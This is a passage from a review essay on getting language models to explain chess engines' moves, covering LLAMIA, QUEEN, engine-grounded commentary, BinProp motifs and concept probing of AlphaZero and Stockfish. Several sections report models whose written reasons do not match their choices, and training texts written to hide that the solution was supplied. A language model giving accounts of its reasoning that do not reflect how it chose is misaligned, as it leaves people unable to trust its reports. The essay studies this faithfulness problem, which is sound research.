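Even that result is odd in one respect, because S I and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict puzzle interest from the same layer of BT4, and its predictions had a correlation of −0.07 with the votes. If the activations contain what people like about a puzzle, it is unclear why this network couldn't find it. LLAMIA may need its language model to combine the information, for instance by comparing several positions, or the small network may just have been bad. The second explanation seems more likely,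 because the small network got only 14 percent right when predicting human moves. Stockfish's first choice matches the human move 39 percent of the time, so a network that merely recovered Leela's top move should have done far better. If the small network was bad, this control is little evidence about what the activations contain.

### Do the tokens carry Leela's information?

Extra tokens might help just by giving the language model more room to compute. To test this, S I and colleagues filled the 32 slots with tokens from ChessCLIP, another network that encodes chess positions but isn't a strong player. This version scored 0.29 for commentary and 0.08 for interest. They also retrained LLAMIA with some of its tokens swapped for tokens from random other positions. The commentary mark fell from 0.75 to 0.70 with four of the 32 swapped, and to 0.63 with eight. That is only about a third of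 the way down to the text-only twin's mark, though the paper describes it as a collapse towards the twin. There is no result for swapping all 32, but the steady decline shows that the content of the tokens matters.

Another experiment used older and weaker Leela networks. The commentary score rose with each stronger network, from 0.52 with T72, a convolutional network rated about 2000 without search, to 0.75 with BT4, which the paper rates at about 2810. Together, these tests make a convincing case that LLAMIA uses information specific to Leela.

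They don't identify that information. Tokens from T72 led to better commentary than the twin wrote when given BT4's moves and evaluations, even though BT4 is about 800 points stronger than T72. A lack of strong chess advice therefore can't fully explain the twin's weaker commentary. The tokens may give Qwen3 a reliable representation of the board, which smaller language models often misread from text. ChessCLIP's failure is evidence against this explanation only if ChessCLIP represents the board well.

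### What twelve players preferred

S I and colleagues also recruited twelve players from university chess clubs, all rated at least 1700. Each player compared LLAMIA's comments with the twin's on the same 15 positions. The players preferred LLAMIA's comments in 72.2 percent of the 180 judgments and had no preference in another 10 percent. On five-point scales, LLAMIA's comments scored 4.30 for accuracy and 4.20 for insight, and the twin's scored 3.20 and 2.50.

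The researchers call the two systems' accuracy comparable, but a gap of 1.1 points on a five-point scale is large. They stress the gap in insight, and think words can describe what is happening on the board but don't convey why a move is strong. The simpler reading is that LLAMIA's comments were better all round. All 180 judgments also concern the same 15 positions, so a single comment that happened to be good could account for up to twelve favorable judgments.

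The players also estimated who stood better, and by how much, after reading each system's comment. In complex positions, their estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with Stockfish's after they read LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 after the twin's and 0.15 with no comment. There were only five complex positions, but the difference is big enough to take seriously as evidence that the comments helped people judge the positions. A comment can do that just by stating correctly who is winning, whatever reasons it gives.

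None of these tests required LLAMIA to explain a move that Leela chose. Its commentary data come from 1,900 games narrated on Agadmator's YouTube channel, and the single-move task is to explain what the human player was trying to do. LLAMIA uses Leela as a source of information about the position when it writes about these moves. S I and colleagues describe their method as giving "faithful access" to a chess network, meaning that the network's expertise survives the transfer to the language model, not that the text truthfully describes how the network picks a move.

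### How QUEEN is connected to Leela

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026) presents QUEEN, a system built by Princeton researchers, which has to explain moves that it chooses itself. QUEEN joins BT5, a Leela network with 240 million parameters, to SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion.

Instead of inserting extra tokens into the text, QUEEN uses cross-attention. The researchers added 16 new blocks between the layers of SmolLM3. In each block, the activations for the word in progress form a query, and the block compares this query with 64 keys, one for each square of Leela's board. The better a square's key matches, the more that square contributes to a weighted average of Leela's activations. The block then adds the result to the word's activations:

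new d = d + tanh(α) · attention(d, e)

Here d stands for the word's activations, e for Leela's activations at the matching depth, and α for a single number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new blocks have no effect at first, and training increases their effect only as far as it is useful. Every word has access to all 64 squares. When QUEEN writes about a knight on f6, for example, it might draw most heavily on the f6 square. Leela's early layers feed the early part of SmolLM3, and its later layers feed the later part.

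The researchers compared this cross-attention design with a simpler one, closer to LLAMIA's, that puts one token per square in front of the text. The simpler design was nearly as good at answering questions about the current board. On the hardest questions, about pieces' moves and attacks in future positions, it got 93.2 percent right, while cross-attention got 96.1 percent.

### Learning to see the board

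SmolLM3 can't initially interpret Leela's activations, so the researchers train the system on four sets of questions. The first set is about where the pieces are, such as which pieces are on the g-file. The second is about what they can do, such as which moves give check. The last two sets cover the same topics after a given sequence of one to eight moves. Software generates all the answers. Both networks stay fixed during this stage, and the researchers train only some new tokens for pieces and squares and the connection between the networks. Afterwards, QUEEN answered at least 96 percent of the questions in each set correctly.

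These questions are all about the rules and the board, not which move Leela ranks highest, how it evaluates the position or what its network represents about king safety. Someone who knows the rules and can see the board could answer them all without knowing that Leela exists. The curriculum teaches SmolLM3 to read the board from Leela's activations, which is a sensible foundation for playing chess, but it doesn't train SmolLM3 to describe Leela.

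### Search, written down and learned

The researchers next trained QUEEN on example explanations from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote analyses of 15,000 positions at a cost of about $650. Each analysis gave a recommended move, a main line, a few other promising moves and an evaluation. The researchers removed analyses whose recommended move was illegal or a mistake, which left 8,602. After this training, QUEEN had an estimated rating of 1782.

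It then improved through seven rounds of search and distillation, which means training a model to produce in one go what it previously needed a search to find. In each round, the model starts from a pool of about 400,000 positions and goes through these steps:

1. It analyzes a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish rates all three as poor, Stockfish's own choice replaces the worst of them.
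2. It analyzes the position after each of the three moves. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add chess content of its own.
4. Stockfish's evaluation replaces the number in the text, and the researchers discard the explanation if its main line is worse than the one the model gave at the start.
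5. The model trains on the explanations that are left.

The choice of move in the third step follows a rule from ordinary game search. A position is worth as much as the best position a player can reach from it, seen from the other side:

V(x) = max over moves m of −V(x after m)

Suppose that after the three moves the model evaluates the opponent's position at −0.5, +0.1 and +0.8 pawns. The first move is best because it leaves the opponent worst off, so the original position is worth +0.5. The reasons carry over in the same way. In the merged text, the opponent's problems after the first move become the reason to play it, and what goes wrong after the other two becomes the reason to avoid them. Each round therefore adds roughly one more move of look-ahead to what the model can write without a search.

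The rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, with one drop from 2539 to 2434. The drop may be due to chance. If the researchers tested every version as they tested the final one, each rating depends on only 32 games and has a standard error of something like 80 points.

### Stronger play, weaker concepts

The researchers compared QUEEN with three general-purpose language models and with C1, an earlier small model that explains its moves. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate each explanation from 1 to 5 for "conceptual coherence", which covers whether the explanation uses ideas such as forks, pins and outposts correctly.

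| Model | Rating | Puzzles where the first move was not a mistake | Conceptual coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 2.94 |
| C1 | 514 (lost all 32 games) | 43.2% | 2.16 |

QUEEN is by far the best player in the table and nearly as strong as the median grandmaster, but it ranks fourth out of five for conceptual coherence. Under the judge's instructions, a 3 means that the explanation is broadly right but contains serious errors about patterns or themes, and a 2 means that most of its concepts are wrong. Sol may have rated its own explanations too highly, but that wouldn't explain why Gemini and Luna also scored higher than QUEEN, even though Luna is nearly 900 points weaker as a player.

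QUEEN gets enough out of Leela to play at grandmaster level, but it still misuses words like "outpost". This counts against the idea that a language model with direct access will find the concepts in the activations for itself. The researchers say that repeated search can't teach QUEEN to describe patterns whose descriptions it has never seen, and that false claims can survive from one round to the next. Stockfish's checks would catch a bad move, but not a false remark about a good one.

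In one of the paper's own examples, QUEEN recommends moving the queen to c2 and gives a reasonable main line. But it describes Black's knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

Neither camp has tried adding questions about king safety, space and similar concepts to QUEEN's curriculum, with Stockfish 8's scores as the answers. The low score is a reason to try this, but it doesn't prove that concept vectors would do better.

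### What the encoder contributes

To test how much QUEEN depends on Leela, the researchers replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, which they gave to SmolLM3. They made this comparison at the stage just after the training on Sol's explanations, because the later rounds take a lot of compute. The share of puzzles in which the first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9 to 9.7 percent, and the model lost so badly in full games that its estimated rating was 514, the same as C1's. Keeping Leela but skipping the question curriculum reduced the share of puzzles even further, to 1.3 percent.

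So the language model needs both the activations and training to read them, since either alone achieves little or nothing. QUEEN's moves clearly depend on Leela, but the test can't show what Leela's activations contribute. They may supply chess judgment, such as which moves look strong, or they may mainly supply an accurate representation of the board that a small language model can't assemble from text. LLAMIA at least tried another board encoder. A similar test for QUEEN would need an encoder that represents the board just as precisely but can't play chess.

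The encoder test also measured only move quality, so its result could have been the same even if all of QUEEN's reasons were invented.

### Whose choice does QUEEN explain?

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* tests whether QUEEN simply reconstructs Leela's policy and attaches an explanation afterwards. In 1,000 positions where at least five moves were nearly as good as the best one, QUEEN picked Leela's first choice 46.2 percent of the time, another of Leela's top five moves 39.1 percent of the time, and something else 14.7 percent of the time. The paper treats the 53.8 percent disagreement as evidence that QUEEN isn't just copying.

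It's fairly weak evidence for that. When five moves are almost equally good, Leela may give them almost equal probabilities, and an imperfect copy would often get the order wrong. For example, if Leela gives its top three moves 22, 21 and 20 percent, a copy whose estimates are off by two points would often choose the second or third. A better test of copying would use positions where Leela gives one move a high probability and that move is wrong.

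But in more than half of these positions, QUEEN's text supports a move that Leela did not rank first, so it can't explain Leela's choice. It is about QUEEN's own choice, or just the position. Even where the two pick the same move, their reasons may differ, because seven rounds of training have given QUEEN preferences that Leela doesn't have.

It is an open question whether the text is faithful even to QUEEN. QUEEN writes its analysis before it states its best move, so the analysis could influence the choice. But the choice could equally be settled before the first word, with the analysis just leading up to it. The researchers didn't compare QUEEN's moves with and without the analysis, which would be a simple first check.

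The paper describes the gap in playing strength between QUEEN and Leela as a form of verbalization debt. S I and colleagues use the term differently, to mean what a language model loses when it gets text instead of activations. QUEEN gets Leela's activations and still plays worse than Leela, so direct access doesn't remove every loss.

### Where the words come from

A language model that reads Leela's activations could, in theory, learn to report what Leela computes. It will only do so if something in its training favours true reports over other good explanations. In both systems, one can trace where the words come from and what decides which texts the model learns from:

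| Training step | Source of the words | What the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| LLAMIA, first stage | Mostly Leela's moves and evaluations in set phrases | Matching Leela's output |
| LLAMIA, second stage (commentary) | LLAMIA's own attempts | GPT-4o's marks and overlap with human commentary |
| QUEEN, first explanations | GPT-5.6 Sol | A recommended move that passes Stockfish's check |
| QUEEN, seven later rounds | QUEEN's own analyses, merged by Qwen3.8 | Moves and lines that pass Stockfish's checks |

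Only LLAMIA's first stage rewards agreement with Leela, and only on Leela's preferred move and its evaluation of the position. No step in either system compares a stated reason with the computation behind Leela's move. GPT-5.6 Sol never received Leela's activations, so its 8,602 explanations can't have been based on them. If LLAMIA wrote that a move was strong because of a weak pawn, but Leela had ranked it first because of a mating attack, GPT-4o couldn't detect the mismatch and would give the comment a good mark as long as the pawn really was weak.

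Some true reports may still emerge. If Leela detects a real threat, mentioning it is a good way to earn a high score, and the language model may find it most easily by reading the activations. But training would reward the same sentence just as much if the language model had worked out the threat from the position of the pieces.

A second version of QUEEN can help show how the reasons change when the first texts change. It was trained with templates based on Stockfish's hand-written formula in place of Sol's explanations. For each move, software calculated how much concepts such as king safety, threats and space changed, and put up to three of the largest changes into words. This is close to the shortcut recommended for CCC in the substitution objection. The second version was rated higher at first, at 2115 against 1782, and was still ahead after three rounds of search and distillation, at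 2497 against 2346. The paper doesn't report the second version's conceptual coherence.

Both versions recommend the queen move to c2. The original's reasons are that the queen supports the centre and prepares to connect the rooks, and in its main line a rook goes to the d-file on the next turn. One of the second version's reasons is that the queen move avoids committing a rook to the d-file too early. Both explanations may be defensible as chess. But both versions receive the same activations from the same Leela network, so the difference between their reasons must come from how the researchers trained them to write.

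## The case for judging explanations by their chess, without looking inside the network

A student who reads QUEEN's two explanations of the queen move to c2 will mostly want to know which explains the chess better. Researchers are the ones who would ask whether either matches what Leela's network computed. On this view, an explanation is good if it is true of the position and helps someone play, and people can check its truth and usefulness without looking at the network's activations.

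The way engines work supports this view, since no single set of activations contains the reasons for a Stockfish move. The search returns a move, an evaluation and a principal variation, and anyone with a board can play through the variation.

Software can also check many statements about a position. *Hallucinations on the Board* gives the example of a comment that moving the queen to e4 centralizes it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares its entry along the e-file. Chess tools confirm that the queen is now in the centre, but show that it doesn't attack b4 and that a pawn on e5 blocks the file. There is no equally quick way to check a claim about what a network computed.

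### Giving a language model the engine's verdict

In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee and colleagues used an engine's output to steer a language model. They collected comments on 373,919 moves from GameKnot, the forum that also supplied GAC's training data. Small models tagged each comment with details such as whether the commenter considered the move good or a blunder, and which alternative they suggested. The researchers trained BART, a language model from before the chatbot era, to write a comment from the position, the move and the tags.

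When the system comments on a new game, it uses Leela to choose the tags. It compares the chance of winning after the move with the chance after Leela's preferred move, and tags the move as a mistake or a blunder if the gap is large enough. BART then writes a comment that matches the tag. The comment can therefore reflect a superhuman engine's evaluation, even though BART learned to write from amateurs' comments.

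Crowdworkers who had passed a short checkmate test preferred these comments to GAC's in 72 to 75 percent of samples, depending on the type of comment. Most of that margin probably comes from BART. The full system won only 54 to 59 percent of comparisons against a BART model that received the position but no tags, with a standard error of about 5 points on each figure. Even a version that received neither the position nor the move won 45 percent of the comparisons for move descriptions. Readers' preferences are clearly a crude measure of comment quality, which is a reason to want tests on the board.

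A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee a correct reason. One of the system's comments begins with an exclamation mark, the usual sign for a good move, and the engine also rates the move as good. Leela supplied that verdict, but BART had to generate the reason on its own. The comment says that neither of White's rooks can move, which is false.

### Putting the engine's main line into words

C1, the small model that lost all its games in the comparison with QUEEN, learned from texts based on a principal variation, which gives a language model much more information than a verdict does. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Stockfish solve chess puzzles and asked Gemini 3 Flash to explain the solutions. Gemini received the winning move, the principal variation, the puzzle's difficulty and themes such as "fork". The researchers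 told it to write as if it were working out the answer and never to mention that it had been given the solution, an approach they call "feigned discovery".

They trained C1 on about 39,600 of these texts, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it only when its final move matched Stockfish's. C1 then solved 48.1 percent of 900 test puzzles, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.8 percent when it had to find the answers itself. C1 used an average of 178 tokens per puzzle, compared with Gemini's 6,418. Writing the texts as if the answer were being discovered seems to make them better training material. In a smaller experiment with about 8,000 texts, the model solved 20.1 percent of the puzzles when trained on texts written this way and 16.3 percent when trained on texts that weren't.

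Tang and colleagues overstate what their method does when they say that it captures the engine's full reasoning process. They treat the principal variation as that process, but the variation is only what remains after the search has rejected everything else. A text based on it can explain very well why the winning line works, but it can't describe how Stockfish found the line, so its account of the discovery is invented by design.

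The researchers themselves suspect that the texts don't capture the logic of harder puzzles. Reinforcement learning helped C1 with easier puzzles, but its success rate in the hardest group went from 26 to 22 percent. (There were only 100 puzzles in that group, so the drop could easily be chance.)

Rewarding only the final move can also damage the reasoning that leads up to it. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught the language model Qwen3-8B to write its analysis in a fixed format, with a likely continuation and a chance of winning for each of three candidate moves. They then compared reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right move with a version that also rewarded each claim in the analysis that agreed with Stockfish, giving more weight to the kinds of claim the model was worst at.

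| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the move only | Reward for the move and the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in the chance of winning | 31 points | 45 points | 22 points |
| Continuation matches Stockfish's | 32.3% | 18.3% | 37.6% |
| Final choice is the move the text rates highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

When rewarded only for its move, the model became much better at choosing moves and worse at analyzing them. In more than a quarter of positions, it chose a move that its own text didn't rate highest. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives an extreme example from another model, which wrote about moving the king to f2 and activating the rooks, then played b2 to b3, a move it hadn't mentioned. C1 was also rewarded only for its move, so the reasons it gives may have suffered in the same way.

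Rewarding the claims as well repaired the analysis without making the moves worse. This is a strong practical argument for judging explanations by their chess, because software can check such claims with little enough computation to use them in training. The repair doesn't make the text faithful to how the language model chose its move, though, because the model could learn to give the highest number to a move it had already selected.

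### Testing a description by playing it out

A text can be accurate in every detail and still leave a player unsure what to do, so Cui and colleagues give the text to a player and see how well the player does with it.

The method first builds a strategy from Stockfish's choices. A complete strategy would need an answer to every possible reply, so the method prunes the tree of continuations, keeping only Stockfish's best move at each of the player's turns and the three best replies at each of the opponent's. For a puzzle of a move, a reply and another move, the pruned tree has one first move, three replies and three answers, seven moves in all. A language model called the verbalizer then turns the tree into a short description.

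The player reads the description and makes the first move. Stockfish proposes three strong replies, the player answers each of them, and the test continues from whichever one the player handled worst. At the end, Stockfish evaluates the position, and a formula turns the evaluation into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · c))

Here c is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. Suppose a description covers only the most likely reply. The player responds well to that reply and ends up three pawns ahead, for a score of 0.75, but responds badly to another and ends up a pawn behind, for a score of 0.41. The result is the lower score, 0.41. A test that followed only the most likely reply would have given 0.75, even though the description leaves out the other reply.

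Cui and colleagues ran this test on 100 puzzles with two language models as players, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. These are the results when o3 wrote the descriptions:

| What the player received | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Only the position | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Concept keywords | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| A description based on keywords | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| A description based on the tree | 0.81 | 0.58 |
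| The same description after revision | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| The tree itself, as structured text | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Stockfish's own moves would have scored 0.88. The raw tree did better than a first draft in prose, so putting the strategy into words lost some information. After o3 criticized and revised its drafts, the prose did as well as the tree. Revision made gpt-oss-120b's descriptions worse, presumably because it didn't know enough chess to spot what was missing.

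Concept keywords alone did not help o3 and helped gpt-oss-120b only somewhat. Descriptions based on the keywords helped gpt-oss-120b more, but partly because o3 had added its own concrete moves to them. Those moves weren't always good. In one puzzle, the descriptions recommended capturing with the queen, although Black's only legal capture was to take a rook with the king.

This counts against the idea that a list of concepts can replace concrete moves, but not necessarily against CCC. Puzzles require exact moves, and a keyword like "fork" doesn't tell the player which piece to move. Knowing that a move is about king safety might be more useful in a quiet position with no forced line.

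The raw tree's success also shows a limit of the test. The tree contains moves but no reasons, yet no description gave o3 a better score. The test measures how well a text conveys Stockfish's moves, which is what Cui and colleagues mean by "faithful", and a text can do that even if it contains errors. In another puzzle, o3 correctly recommended taking on d5 with the queen but said this won a pawn, when the piece on d5 was a knight. The test would not penalize a player who ignored the mistake and took the piece.

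Thirty university students also took a version of the test, with 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. Each student tried ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3. They averaged 0.44 without help, 0.53 with the book's solution and 0.51 with o3's description, where perfect play would have scored 0.72. When only the opponent's best reply counted, the averages were 0.45, 0.57 and 0.60. Both kinds of text helped, but with only thirty students, the differences between them are too small to show which helped more.

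The students had the text on the screen while they played, so the study shows that they could follow the advice but not that they learned anything they could use in their next game.

### Reasons written as small programs

Press and Golubev (2026) test the reasons themselves in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. Their method, BinProp, explains why Stockfish prefers one move to another by finding "motifs", features that tend to be present after the better move and absent after the weaker one. Each motif is a short Python program that takes a position and returns true or false, which leaves little room for vagueness.

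To score motifs, Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gives an advantage of about a pawn and an alternative loses most or all of it. Stockfish generated three groups of later positions for each:

- **Positives** come after the best move, and the advantage is still there.
- **Negatives** come after the weaker move.
- **Nearby negatives** also come after the best move, but the player has since made a weaker move and lost the advantage.

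The researchers show a language model four positive and four negative positions, and the model proposes a motif. They then test the motif on eight new positions from each group and score it by the lowest of the three success rates.

In one of their examples, Black's best move is to capture a pawn on d4, and the alternative is to capture on b5 with the queen. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the positives and false in the negatives, so it helps identify which move Black played. But it doesn't explain why the move was good, because in a nearby negative Black still has the pawn on d6 and no longer has the advantage. Suppose the motif is true in all eight positives, false in all eight negatives, and true in seven of the eight nearby negatives. Its success rates are then 100, 100 and 12.5 percent, so it scores 12.5 percent.

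Language models produce many such brittle motifs when simply asked to explain a move. One of Claude Fable 5's motifs checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent when asked this way.

BinProp instead has the model build a library of general motifs first. At each of 100 steps, the model proposes a program, and software runs it on 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better and 100,000 where that player is clearly worse. For example, "ahead in material" is true in 61.5 percent of the better positions and 5.5 percent of the worse ones, a gap of 56 points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap is more than one point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a stronger one in the library. The model then gets the result and proposes another program. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks up to three motifs from the library, favouring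 those that have a large gap and fit the example positives and negatives.

Fable 5's average rose from 3.1 to 29.6 percent with this method, and the averages of the other seven models rose too, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain could be chance. Comments that Fable 5 wrote using CCC scored 5.1 percent, and plans in the style of Cui and colleagues scored 2.4 to 2.8 percent. That comparison is rather unfair to the other two methods, because Fable 5 first had to translate their prose into programs, and a plan like "recapture with the pawn" was never meant to describe a whole family of positions.

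The score of 29.6 percent is hard to interpret because scoring uses the lowest of three success rates. By that measure, a program that returned true or false at random for each position would average about 35 percent, more than any method in the chess test. Real features tend to be present in nearly all of a group of similar positions or nearly none, so a bad motif often scores zero. Fable 5 probably has a higher average because fewer of its motifs fail completely, not because its typical motif is reliable.

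There is better evidence that the score tracks chess knowledge. Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs to build simple evaluators and tested how often these agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

It's less clear that the feedback matters. In shorter runs, three of the four best models did better when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier results. Each condition had only one run, so this is weak evidence that much of the improvement may come from filtering ideas against 200,000 positions.

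Fifteen titled players also compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, but the 95 percent confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9 percent includes 50 percent, so they may have had no real preference. The players read prose that a script and GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the programs, whereas the scores apply to the programs themselves.

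Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether motifs "reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". A motif about attackers near the king might fit because Stockfish's network gives higher scores to positions with such attackers, or because positions with many attackers tend to contain winning tactics, which the search finds one by one. BinProp would give the same explanation in both cases.

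### When the network's own reason matters

An explanation could pass all these tests and still be wrong about why a network chose the move. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, "the pawn has to take, and the rook mates on h4" is true, and anyone who follows it will win. But a network might pick the knight move only because a knight on g6 near the enemy king is often strong, without computing anything about the mate. If Black had a bishop that could capture the rook on h4, the same network might give up its knight for nothing, and a reader could not have predicted this weakness from the explanation.

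For teaching, this doesn't matter, because the mate works whatever the network computed. The children's book in Cui and colleagues' study teaches tactics without explaining how a computer would find them. A faithful report could even be worse for a student, because "knights on g6 are often strong" is a less useful lesson than the mate. A faithful account of a blunder could teach bad chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* makes the related point that an explanation can only be as good as the move it explains.

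This is a convincing reply for forced wins, which a student can check on the board. It's harder to apply to a claim like "the knight belongs on d5", which no short variation proves. *Hallucinations on the Board* leaves purely strategic claims out of its measure of accuracy, and it didn't test whether comments help their intended readers. The argument that usefulness is enough would be stronger if researchers had measured how well students play some time after reading the explanations. Schut and colleagues' study of grandmasters measured later performance, but it didn't measure the effect of text.

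The network's own reason for a move does matter to someone deciding whether to trust the network in a position nobody can check. If a good move was based on a crude pattern, the next move based on that pattern may be a blunder. The reason also matters to someone hoping to learn new chess ideas from the network.

Finding a network's errors is the clearest case where an explanation needs more than correct chess. Suppose Leela's network, playing without search, chooses a losing move. Stockfish can find the refutation, and a language model can use it to explain why the move loses. But a developer who wants to fix the network needs to know why it chose the move. The network may have failed to account for the opponent's reply, or it may have accounted for the reply and misevaluated the endgame that follows. The developer would add different training positions in each case. The position, the blunder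 and the refutation are the same in both cases, so the developer can't learn which error to fix from even a perfect comment on them.

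## Does the network represent human chess concepts, and does it use them?

A developer who wants to know why Leela's network blundered needs a vocabulary for describing its activations, and the obvious choice is that of human chess. This works only if the network represents concepts like king safety and those representations affect its moves. There is good evidence that chess networks represent many human concepts, but much weaker evidence that they use them.

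### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero trained only on its own games, so it can't have learned human concepts from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts in its network. They tested for the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation formula and for 116 features they programmed themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the enemy queen.

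The network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. For every concept, every layer and a series of versions saved during training, the researchers fitted a separate linear probe:

g(x) = w · a(x) + b

Here a(x) is the list of activations for position x, w the weights and b a constant. For concepts with a numerical score, they chose the weights to minimise

average of (g(x) − c(x))² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

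over 100,000 positions, where c(x) is the concept's value according to Stockfish 8 or their own program. The λ term is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. A probe that relies on only a few activations has less scope to work out the concept for itself.

They scored each probe on new positions by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. Suppose Stockfish 8 scores four positions −2, −1, 1 and 2 for king safety, and the probe gives −1, −1, 1 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 10, so r² is 0.8. Always guessing the average would give 0. The positions came from a random sample of human games, so this is a harder test than sorting the extreme positions used for CCC's probes.

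Many of the probes predicted their concepts well. In a longer early version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reported that the probe for Stockfish 8's total score reached an r² above 0.75 at layer 10 once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. For many concepts, the probes' scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rose quickly across the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10.

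Probes of the raw input and of the untrained network did badly on many of these concepts. The input contains the information, since one can calculate the concepts from the board, but training rearranged it so that a weighted sum of the network's activations could extract it.

The timing also fits how AlphaZero played. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, compared games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces crudely and that this was largely fixed by 32,000 steps. The main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. This suggests that the concepts matter to AlphaZero's play, but much else in the network changed over the same period.

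### Where the probes failed

Probes could barely detect some concepts at any layer, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. The penalty on weights, which limits a probe to a few activations, may partly explain this. If a network stores "this pawn is weak" separately for each square, such a probe would cover the squares where weak pawns are most common and miss the rest.

Probes also had difficulty predicting Stockfish 8's overall score for threats, but they could detect quite accurately whether a player could capture the enemy queen or was facing mate in one. The network therefore seems to compute particular threats but may weigh them differently from Stockfish 8.

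McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish 8's total score was furthest from the actual score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish 8 did, Black's queen was open to capture, typically halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish 8's formula can ignore this because its search plays out the exchange before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to account for the capture. Here the activations contain something that Stockfish 8's scores leave out, which is what CCC would need in order to answer the substitution objection.

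In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, material and imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* found a similar drop in a transformer with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, compared with only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers.

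A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is missing. The network may use the concept for an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, showed that linear probes can miss information for the second reason. Pálsson trained a network to compress a chess position and then rebuild it. The network got better at rebuilding whether White had a queen, so the compressed version must have contained more information about the queen. A probe that was itself a small neural network tracked this improvement, but a linear probe didn't.

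McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. So human concepts describe the network worst in the layers closest to the move output.

### Two versions of king safety

Stockfish 14.1 could evaluate positions with either its hand-written formula or its neural network. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared the two on 100,000 positions. They tried to predict both the formula's and the network's evaluations from the formula's concepts, adding the concepts one at a time in random orders. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount that adding it raised r².

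| Concept | Contribution to the formula's evaluation | Contribution to the network's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (how easy the ending is to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The contributions of all 13 concepts add up to 1.00 for the formula, as they should, and to about 0.75 for the network. The paper's text, however, states that the concepts explain less than half of the network's evaluation. On either figure, a weighted sum of the formula's concepts leaves a good part of the network's evaluation unexplained.

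King safety contributed very little to the network's evaluation, and probes of the network's first hidden layer predicted it poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson nevertheless conclude that the network has a better way of evaluating king safety than the formula does. In positions where the two disagreed about who was better, they found that the formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluations of such attacks were more realistic.

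This is a problem for any explanation built on probes. "King safety" may well be the right phrase for what the network computes, but a probe trained on the formula's scores is trained to predict a different quantity with the same name. The probe will appear to work less well the more the network's version improves on the formula's.

### Predicting what a commentator will mention

Human commentary is another source of labels. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 10,000 Go games with comments by volunteer reviewers. They ran the positions through two Go networks and trained linear probes to predict which of 30 common Go terms each comment contained. One network had learned by imitating recorded games and the other mainly by playing against itself.

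They scored the probes by how often a randomly chosen comment with the term received a higher prediction than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone that approaches a corner, scored 0.91 for both networks. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored only 0.69 and 0.73. Commentators often don't mention an atari because the players can see it. Probes for patterns that software had detected on the board averaged 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms.

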